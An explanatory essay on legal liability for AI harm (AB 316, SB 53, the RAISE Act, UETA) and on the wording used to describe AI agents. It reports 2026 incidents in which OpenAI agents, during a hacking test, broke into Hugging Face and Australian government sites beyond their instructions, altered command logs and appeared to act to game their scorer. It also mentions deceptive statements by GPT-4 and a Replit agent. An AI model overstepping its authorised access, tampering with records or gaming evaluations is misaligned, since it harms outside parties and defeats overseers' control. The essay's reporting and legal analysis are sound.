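The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from older law about pre-programmed tools. In an email reproduced in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

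Hedley's criticism is fair about negligence. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model or how much testing would have been enough. Without anyone having to decide that the chatbot was responsible, another company could win by proving that it took reasonable care, for example by checking its chatbot on thousands of questions and correcting the errors.

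### California's ban on one defence

In October 2025 California went further and banned the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the rule covers users as well as developers, a small firm that runs an AI agent cannot make this argument either.

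Under the section, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, they may also present evidence of other parties' comparative fault (their share of the blame). Suppose the assistant in the disk-space example had deleted the user's photos and the user sued the company that made the assistant.

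| The company's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The assistant deleted the photos autonomously, so we are not liable" | Barred |
| "The disk had already failed before the command ran" | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this" | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The user saved a rule that let `rm` run without a question" | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |

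Under AB 316, the user would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for holding the company liable. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

The text also does not mention any share of fault for the AI itself. If the photos were worth $10,000 and a jury put 60 percent of the fault on the company and 40 percent on the user, the user would recover $6,000. If the jury could shift 15 percentage points of the company's share to the AI, which has no money, the user would recover only $4,500.

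The distinction between the first and third rows of the table is less firm than it looks. A company could argue that harm was unforeseeable because no one wrote the command involved or had seen the sequence it was part of. It would have used largely the same facts to argue that the AI acted autonomously. But foreseeability concerns what the company could have known, so a plaintiff can answer with earlier incidents, test results and the company's own warnings. As such evidence accumulates, the defence should become harder to use.

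*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, the bill's author, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which fits the text better because the bill removes one argument and leaves the rest of negligence law in place.

### Models as the subjects of verbs

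AB 316 applies to harm that is already the subject of a lawsuit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require developers to prepare for serious harm and report it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

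Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Several phrases in which the model does something appear in both full texts, which are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

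| Phrase in both laws | What it triggers | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| "a frontier model doing any of the following", in the definition of catastrophic risk | A published plan for managing such risks, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", one item in that definition | The same plan and summaries, and an incident report if catastrophic harm follows | Large frontier developers for the plan and summaries; all frontier developers for the report |
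| "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | An incident report, if further conditions apply | All frontier developers |
| "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" | An account, in the published plan, of how the company handles this risk in internal use | Large frontier developers |

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require developers to disclose an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation in California. New York's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are a tenth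 of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The laws don't always make the model the subject. Another reportable incident is "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or injury, where the implied subject is whoever had control. The developer must still report it by the same deadline.

The laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. With this wording, the drafters avoid saying that a model can commit theft, which normally requires intent. But a person who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake hasn't stolen it, so a court would have to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted, which the laws don't specify. They list cyberattacks separately, without the comparison to a human.

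"Deceptive techniques" raises a similar problem, because neither law defines "deceptive". If the phrase means techniques that tend to mislead, a log that shows one command while the system runs another would qualify. If the phrase requires an intention to mislead, a developer could cite the arguments about models' goals and conclude that it had nothing to report. The developer first decides whether to report, so the broader reading better serves the laws' stated purpose.

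That reading still wouldn't make every deceptive output reportable. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the July intrusion, some agents altered the software that records commands, during a test designed to measure hacking. It is debatable whether this met the conditions. The break-in fits the description of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

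Fortune (2026) reported on another case, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. It found that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, which these thresholds help to explain. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and within two for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki.

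Both state laws are also relevant to Newport's distinction between a model and its harness. They exclude harm caused by a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A model that selected every command in an attack would presumably have contributed materially, even though other software ran the commands. This test allows several contributors, so nobody has to attribute the harm to the model or the harness alone.

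Unlike AB 316, New York's RAISE Act states that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A lawyer could try to present the model's autonomy as such a factor. However, the clause only preserves arguments available elsewhere in the law, and those arguments may still fail.

### The electronic agent

American contract law described software as an agent long before these statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or the terms.

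For example, a shop's stock program might detect overnight that paper is running low and order 500 boxes from a supplier's program. The contract is between the two businesses, so the shop owes the supplier money and neither program owes anything. The act's official comment calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, with no volition of its own. The word "agent" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the ordinary law of agency, where an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else.

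The act treats dealing with a program differently from dealing with a person in one respect. A human clerk might ask a customer who orders 50 instead of 5 whether they wanted 50. If a customer makes that mistake with a program that offers no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel the effect of the error by acting promptly and meeting certain other conditions.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent buys something its user had forbidden. A human employee who orders a yacht without permission may not bind the employer, if the seller had no reason to think the employee had authority. An AI agent treated as a tool has no authority to exceed, which suggests that its user must pay. Yet the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only when the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A user could argue that a forbidden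 purchase is not attributable to them, and a court might ask what the seller could have known. The 1999 comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act anticipated programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

### OpenAI and the Australian health portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had an experimental model research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

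OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that "An OpenAI model identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) cover OpenAI's later public statement, which followed a longer review. IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records.

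OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which states that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee. He said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to" and this "should not have happened", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

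The models are the subject of both sentences, and the company apologised in both cases. Kwon also described the agents as tools. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that people can use agents "in an accidental way", and that this had happened here. He accepted fault under either description. Unlike Grok's "apology", his statements came from an officer with authority to speak for the company, and the committee could question him about them.

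Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "We did not intend for this activity to occur". The company could still be at fault, just as a careless driver can be at fault for a crash he didn't intend. Some of the fault also lay in people's delay afterwards, which no description of the model could excuse. Kwon called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have told the affected agencies much sooner.

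An apology to parliament does not establish legal liability. The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources initially thought this unlikely, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying a report by the broadcaster ABC. Many computer offences require a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if nobody at OpenAI knew what the model was doing.

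Whether access was "unauthorised" also has to be checked site by site. OpenAI identified activity at four Australian agencies. At one, the AI agents downloaded material that appears to have been public, and their attempts to bypass access controls failed. At another, they used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says that whether the information should have been accessible depends on the agency's policies. The answer would be the same whatever the model believed or wanted.

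Australian ministers have made developers' responsibility for autonomous agents a priority for legislation planned for 2027. Such a law could describe an agent as having "accessed" a system and fine the company that ran it, just as SB 53 refers to a model "evading" control and requires its developer to report. Neither wording would settle whether the system acts in the philosophical sense. The law can make people pay for damage done by their neglected tree, dog or employee, although the employee acts, the tree doesn't, and philosophers could disagree about whether the dog does. AB 316 also leaves the question open for AI. It prevents defendants from claiming as a defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it doesn't deny that a system can do so.

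## Advice on wording, and the case against strict avoidance

A court can order a company to pay for damage without deciding whether its AI system acted, but a reporter covering the damage has to choose a verb. Several organisations and scholars now advise on which ones to avoid. Most of this advice is sound for words about feelings, but applying it strictly to every human-like word can remove true and useful information about what a system did.

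### The case for restraint

The advice is older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the American AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope parts of a program can do. Bender and Inie quote his remark that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He suggested calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince someone that G0034 does part of what understanding involves. According to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted making the mistakes he ridiculed.

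Writers can use the same test on a sentence, such as one stating that the disk-space assistant "understood" the user's request. If G0034 replaces "understood", readers learn nothing from the sentence until the writer adds that the model output a command to list the folder sizes and then one to delete the largest folder. Readers can then judge whether "understood" is the right word. The test doesn't show that the word is wrong. McDermott called the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so he allowed that a program might deserve its name.

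Bender and Inie apply the complaint to ordinary sentences about AI. They object to verbs of thinking and feeling, and even to "ignore", which implies that the system could have paid attention. They also object to "asked", "told" and "lied", because these words imply that a system intends to communicate. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, for example by saying that a model is "good for" summarising documents rather than "good at" it.

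In June 2026 the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 published a guide to alternative wording. A passage reproduced in *Buttondown on How to talk about AI* recommends presenting algorithms as tools or products and avoiding job titles such as "tutor". For "AI agent", the guide suggests "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". This phrase is longer and hardly more neutral, since a manipulator also acts, and the word would make many readers think of a scheming person.

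Describing systems as tools works well when they do what their users intended. "The student used ChatGPT to draft the essay" is clearer about responsibility than "ChatGPT helped the student." This wording works badly for accidents, however. "OpenAI used AI agents to break into Hugging Face" is false, because nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. To describe an effect that no person chose, a writer usually needs a sentence in which the system does something.

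The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted its own advice on 23 September 2026. According to *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026), AP wrote that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics. In earlier guidance, reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI*, AP also denied that the systems have thoughts or feelings, but added that they can "give the impression that they do".

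The AP, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, also told journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. This advice is more useful than the list of verbs to avoid, and a journalist can follow it without deciding whether machines think.

People at three AI companies objected to the post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review describes the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that AIs "clearly" think and understand. He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes a system that can solve a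 famous open problem in mathematics.

All three work for companies that benefit when their products sound intelligent, but Rozenshtein is right that the advice doesn't need the claim about minds. Shevlin's comparison is weaker, because readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, whereas they have to decide whether to give real AI systems access to their files. Dean Ball's argument supports using "think" to mean solving problems, but not saying that a system feels or wants anything. The AP's four verbs need different evidence, and a single rule for all of them makes this harder to see.

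The rule is also hard to follow consistently. *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), a Russian article on the dispute, suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with a statement that it correctly interprets the request and returns a result. But "interprets" is as much a mental verb as "understands". According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), the AP's own entry for "AI agent", added in May, describes systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution.

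Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, considers some human-like expressions harmless. He says his dog loves him, though he doesn't think of that love in human terms, and he addresses a chatbot as "you" without believing it is alive. He thinks the harm comes from a misleading way of thinking about AI that begins in research and spreads to headlines and policy. He cites Anthropic researchers who compared models that learn to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to become more evil because people call him base.

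Weatherby's distinction is useful because it depends on what people conclude from a word. By that standard, the comparison with Edmund could also be harmless. It could lead researchers to predict that a model trained to cheat on one kind of task will behave badly on others, which they can test. If the model does, they have learned something about its training, whether or not it resembles a Shakespearean villain. The comparison would be misleading if people concluded from it that the model resents how it has been treated.

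### The dispute over "agent civilizations"

A few days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, Patel retold the events in an essay as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations". He compared two agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the message board, and that many later "died trying" to make one of their schemes work. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) describes the essay as compelling "because it was understandable".

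Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, called it "dangerously misleading" and answered it phrase by phrase, in remarks that Roberts quotes. Seth agreed that AI companies urgently need better testing and containment, but wrote that agents don't experience anything, don't figure things out, and can't die because they were never alive.

The phrases in dispute make different kinds of claims. The table gives one example of each, with the evidence it would need.

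| Claim | Patel's wording | Evidence it needs | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Agents were "giddy with excitement" | Good reason to think the system has experiences | Excited text, which training on human writing could produce anyway |
| Knowledge | An agent "figured out how to get the right answer" | Output that uses the information and changes when the information changes | A method that produced correct flags |
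| Purpose | Agents "desperately wanted" to tamper with their transcripts | Several routes to one result, and an end to the attempts once it is reached | Repeated attempts, but no test of what would have ended them |
| Coordination | One agent "was coordinating hundreds" of others | Messages from one run that change what another does | Assignments, replies and shared files |

Seth's objection is strongest against words that describe feelings. The transcripts contain excited messages, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which Patel quotes, but they give no good reason to believe that the agents felt excited. That is enough to leave "giddy" out of a factual account, although the transcripts don't establish Seth's claim that agents experience nothing.

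He is less convincing about knowledge and purpose. He calls agents "lines of code", but no programmer wrote the commands used against Hugging Face. One agent also found a way to generate correct flags. A writer who rejects "figured out" needs another way to say this, or the account will omit an important fact.

Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes Seth as comparing agents to water that "finds its way down a slope". The comparison leaves out how text about the world, even incorrect text, influenced the agents' commands. Water follows the actual slope, whatever anyone writes about it, but the agents had read a paper describing a second check and so spent days trying to fool one that OpenAI had not included in its test.

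Some of Patel's words imply several things at once. "Sacrifice" implies that an agent knew what it would lose, meant to help others and, for many readers, felt something about it. "Died" means "stopped" but also suggests that the agent was alive. "Civilization" refers partly to coordination, which did occur, but it also suggests cities and laws. A writer could instead say that later agents reused messages that earlier ones had left.

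In an addendum, Patel defends "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that he thinks nobody could make sense of otherwise. This is a reasonable defence of some of his wording about purpose and coordination, but not of "giddy", because readers can follow the events without it. He also points out that the agents called themselves a "collective". But a name that a model generates needs the same check as the names researchers choose, which McDermott warned about.

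Seth thinks such language does harm because it distracts people from demanding safeguards and from learning how the software failed, and because it could lead to calls for legal rights for AI. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports a related objection from the economist Christian Catalini, who blames competition between AI companies and thinks human-like language "points attention at the wrong problem".

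The essay does cover the company's failures. Patel calls OpenAI's scoring lazy, describes how the company accidentally set impossible tasks, and complains that there has been no independent investigation of the later break-in at OpenAI. The essay may still affect readers in the way Seth feared. Roberts, who has no technical background, writes that he came away believing the agents were sentient and was unhappy when he learned more. He is only one reader, but his reaction fits the experiment in which people attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching a video that presented them as companions.

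One of the essay's most alarming statements has hardly any human-like wording. Patel wrote that public evidence was "totally consistent" with the agents having copied out their own weights, though he doubted they had. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents had taken over were separate from those with access to the weights. An editor who looked only for mental verbs would have missed this statement, which most needed checking.

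### Do human-like descriptions predict better?

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that describing models in human terms predicts their behaviour much better than calling them "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that only repeat patterns in text. He notes that in the July intrusion, agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, worked for the group without immediate benefit, formed a hierarchy, and sometimes argued or refused. He thinks that people who see the agents as human-like would expect all this, while those who see only a program need a new theory for each kind of cooperation.

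To test this claim fairly, we need a plain description that predicts something. "The model multiplies numbers" is accurate but too general to predict much. A better description would be "OpenAI trained the model on human writing and then trained it to persist and to work with other agents. Runs share the same weights and can read each other's messages." The table compares what we would expect from the two descriptions.

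| Question | Human-like description | Functional description | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will agents with hard tasks use a shared channel? | Yes, people ask each other for help | Yes, because they were trained to work together | They did |
| Will they divide up the work? | Yes, as people do | Yes, as training and human writing suggest | They did |
| Will any of about 1,200 agents alert an outsider? | Probably at least one | Possibly none, since runs of one model tend to respond alike | None did |
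| Will a different harness and instructions matter? | Yes, to some extent | Yes, perhaps enormously, because they change every run's input | In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the rate of compromising outside systems fell more than a hundredfold |

The first two results don't favour either description, and they resemble the examples on Goedecke's list. Goedecke anticipates this reply, saying that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human text to behave like a human already agrees with him. But if every description that mentions human training text counts as human-like, his claim is true almost by definition. The choice between descriptions matters only where their predictions differ.

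The functional description better explains why the agents didn't alert outsiders. Patel himself found their silence so remarkable that he compared it to the Mafia's code. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. The real chance would be higher because people in groups influence each other, but silence is less surprising from runs that share the same weights. Shared weights don't make runs identical, though, and a few agents refused to take part.

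People can easily make either description fit past events, so a proper test would use predictions. Researchers would give one group of forecasters a description of a new system in human terms and another group a functional description containing the same facts. Before the system ran, the forecasters would write down probabilities for what it would do, and the researchers could then compare the two groups' accuracy.

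Goedecke also gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers." The example supports Dennett's intentional stance, which also worked well for the July agents, but it gives no reason to expect other human traits, such as tiredness or pity. Calling the agents "brave comrades", as Patel does, doesn't improve predictions of their behavior.

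Critics often say that describing AI in human terms excuses companies. Goedecke replies that if a group of OpenAI's interns had broken into Hugging Face, we could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had minds. The legal cases support him, since an employer can be liable for what its employees do. But his argument is about what a description logically implies. Readers may draw other conclusions, and experiments on whether they do have had mixed results.

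### Descriptions that hide a danger

The technology journalist Casey Newton is more worried about people who dismiss the event. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he describes the replies to his post about the intrusion in July. Some called it a marketing stunt. Others wrote that agents have no intentions of their own, or that the model was only repeating stories about hackers. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, sees them all as "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

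He answers that a company can be responsible for its models without having full control of them. If an AI system is stealing a firm's data, the firm needs to stop it whether or not the system is sentient. If stories in the training data make such attacks more likely, he thinks that is a reason to worry more.

Newton is right that a system doesn't need a mind to be dangerous. But he was mostly answering social media users, and his criticism doesn't apply to Seth, who rejects the human-like wording and also asks for stronger safeguards. Newton himself describes the danger in fairly plain terms when he writes that the models broke in because "they are trained to achieve objectives" and go to greater and greater lengths to do so. A warning like this needs evidence about the models' goals, but not about their feelings.

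Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped research Patel's essay, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human-like language. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with Seth on style and would prefer writing closer to an official plane crash report. Crash investigators can frighten readers without giving the aircraft a motive, but they usually don't have to explain why one system sent instructions to another, as a report on this incident would.

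### One sentence rewritten three ways

The sentence "The AI escaped and hacked a company to cheat on a test" leaves out whose AI it was and what its instructions were. "Escaped" may lead readers to think that the weights left OpenAI's computers. "To cheat on a test" is only partly right about the motive.

A better version should identify the configured system, the instruction, the steps that the model's output selected, the effect, and the people responsible. A headline has room for only a few words on each:

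> OpenAI cut safeguards for a hacking test; against instructions, its AI agents used exposed logins to break into Hugging Face

This headline is eight words longer than the original. An editor who has to shorten it can cut "used exposed logins to" first. "OpenAI" and "against instructions" should stay so that readers know who ran the system and that nobody ordered the attack. The headline leaves out motive because the evidence about it needs more explanation than fits in a headline.

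An incident summary can give the settings and the order of events:

> In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, since deactivated, on hacking tasks. It switched off its production classifiers, did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, and gave the agents' separate sandboxes access to a shared package store that could reach the internet. OpenAI instructed each agent to retrieve hidden data from one program by using one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the store, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to find out how the test would score them. They used exposed login credentials, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July.

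A research finding should also state what the investigators counted and what remains unknown:

OpenAI ran two models with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks and told each agent to use only one specified flaw. Of about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, about 700 (58 percent) took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face that included using exposed credentials. In an automated reading of 100 participants' chains of thought, the scorer appeared as a reason in 97. Outside investigators could not rerun the main model under different instructions, so they could not test whether this reason explained its behaviour. OpenAI set up the test and limited what the investigators could examine.

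All three versions use "agents", in the engineering sense, as the subject of some verbs. None of them mentions excitement, death or rebellion. The summary includes one claim about purpose, marked as uncertain, and the research finding gives the evidence for that claim and its main weakness. Mallen is therefore right that some words about purpose are hard to avoid, but a writer can leave out words about feelings without losing any facts.

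### Sentences with nobody in them

Avoiding human-like language can produce the opposite error of hiding who or what acted. "Controls were bypassed and third-party data was accessed" contains no mental verbs, so it would pass a strict style check. But a reader can't tell whether a criminal, an employee or an AI agent bypassed the controls. The sentence omits that the model selected the commands, and that the company set up the controls and switched some of them off.

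Changing the passive to the active isn't always enough. "Something went wrong during an evaluation" is active but even less informative. A writer can usually fix such a sentence by asking whose output selected the step and who created the conditions that let it succeed. For the earlier events at OpenAI, a writer might say, "Agents used a flaw in a package store to reach the internet. OpenAI had connected the store to the internet and given the agents a shared login with write access."

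Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for cases where designers, deployers, business customers and users all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Stories about rebellious machines can help them do this, as can sentences that don't mention any people.

### Seven disputed verbs

The table covers seven verbs that writers often use about AI. The third column gives the evidence that would justify using each verb in its ordinary sense.

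| Verb | What it asserts | Evidence that would justify it | More exact alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The system did something, as opposed to something merely happening to it | Logs linking its output to the effect; stronger senses also need a theory of action | "The agent deleted the folder" |
| Decide | It settled on one of several options | A stable preference before the output, which changes when the consequences change | "The model output the command in 80 of 100 runs" |
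| Know | It had correct information and could use it | Output that changes appropriately when the information changes | "The rule was in the model's input" |
| Want | A goal guides what it does | New routes when one is blocked, and an end to the attempts when the goal is reached | "It kept trying other commands after each refusal" |
| Lie | It stated something false in order to mislead | Access to the truth, and a false answer that depends on its effect on the listener | "It generated a false statement" |
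| Escape | Something got out of confinement | Logs or files showing what got out and where it went | "Its commands reached the internet" |
| Go rogue | It broke its instructions and, to many readers, rebelled | The instructions, the violation, and attempts to resist human control | "It attacked a system outside its assigned target" |

Alternatives to human terms aren't always better. If researchers have shown that a model's false answers depend on what the listener already knows, "generated a false statement" leaves out their main finding. A writer should describe that evidence and could reasonably use "deceived". Repeating a long technical phrase in every sentence also makes a report harder to read, so writers can often explain a word like "agent" once and then use it normally.

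Anika Collier Navaroli, a columnist for the Columbia Journalism Review, compares AI agents said to "go rogue" with a child. A young relative of hers got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, she writes. She attributes the episode to good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". The comparison makes "rogue" look silly, but it also credits the child with a motive, and whether AI agents have anything similar is disputed.

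The same verb can suit one incident and not another. "Lied" has some support in the TaskRabbit test, where GPT-4 first wrote that it should make up an excuse. "Generated a false statement" is better for the Replit agent's claim about rollback, which may have been a mistake.
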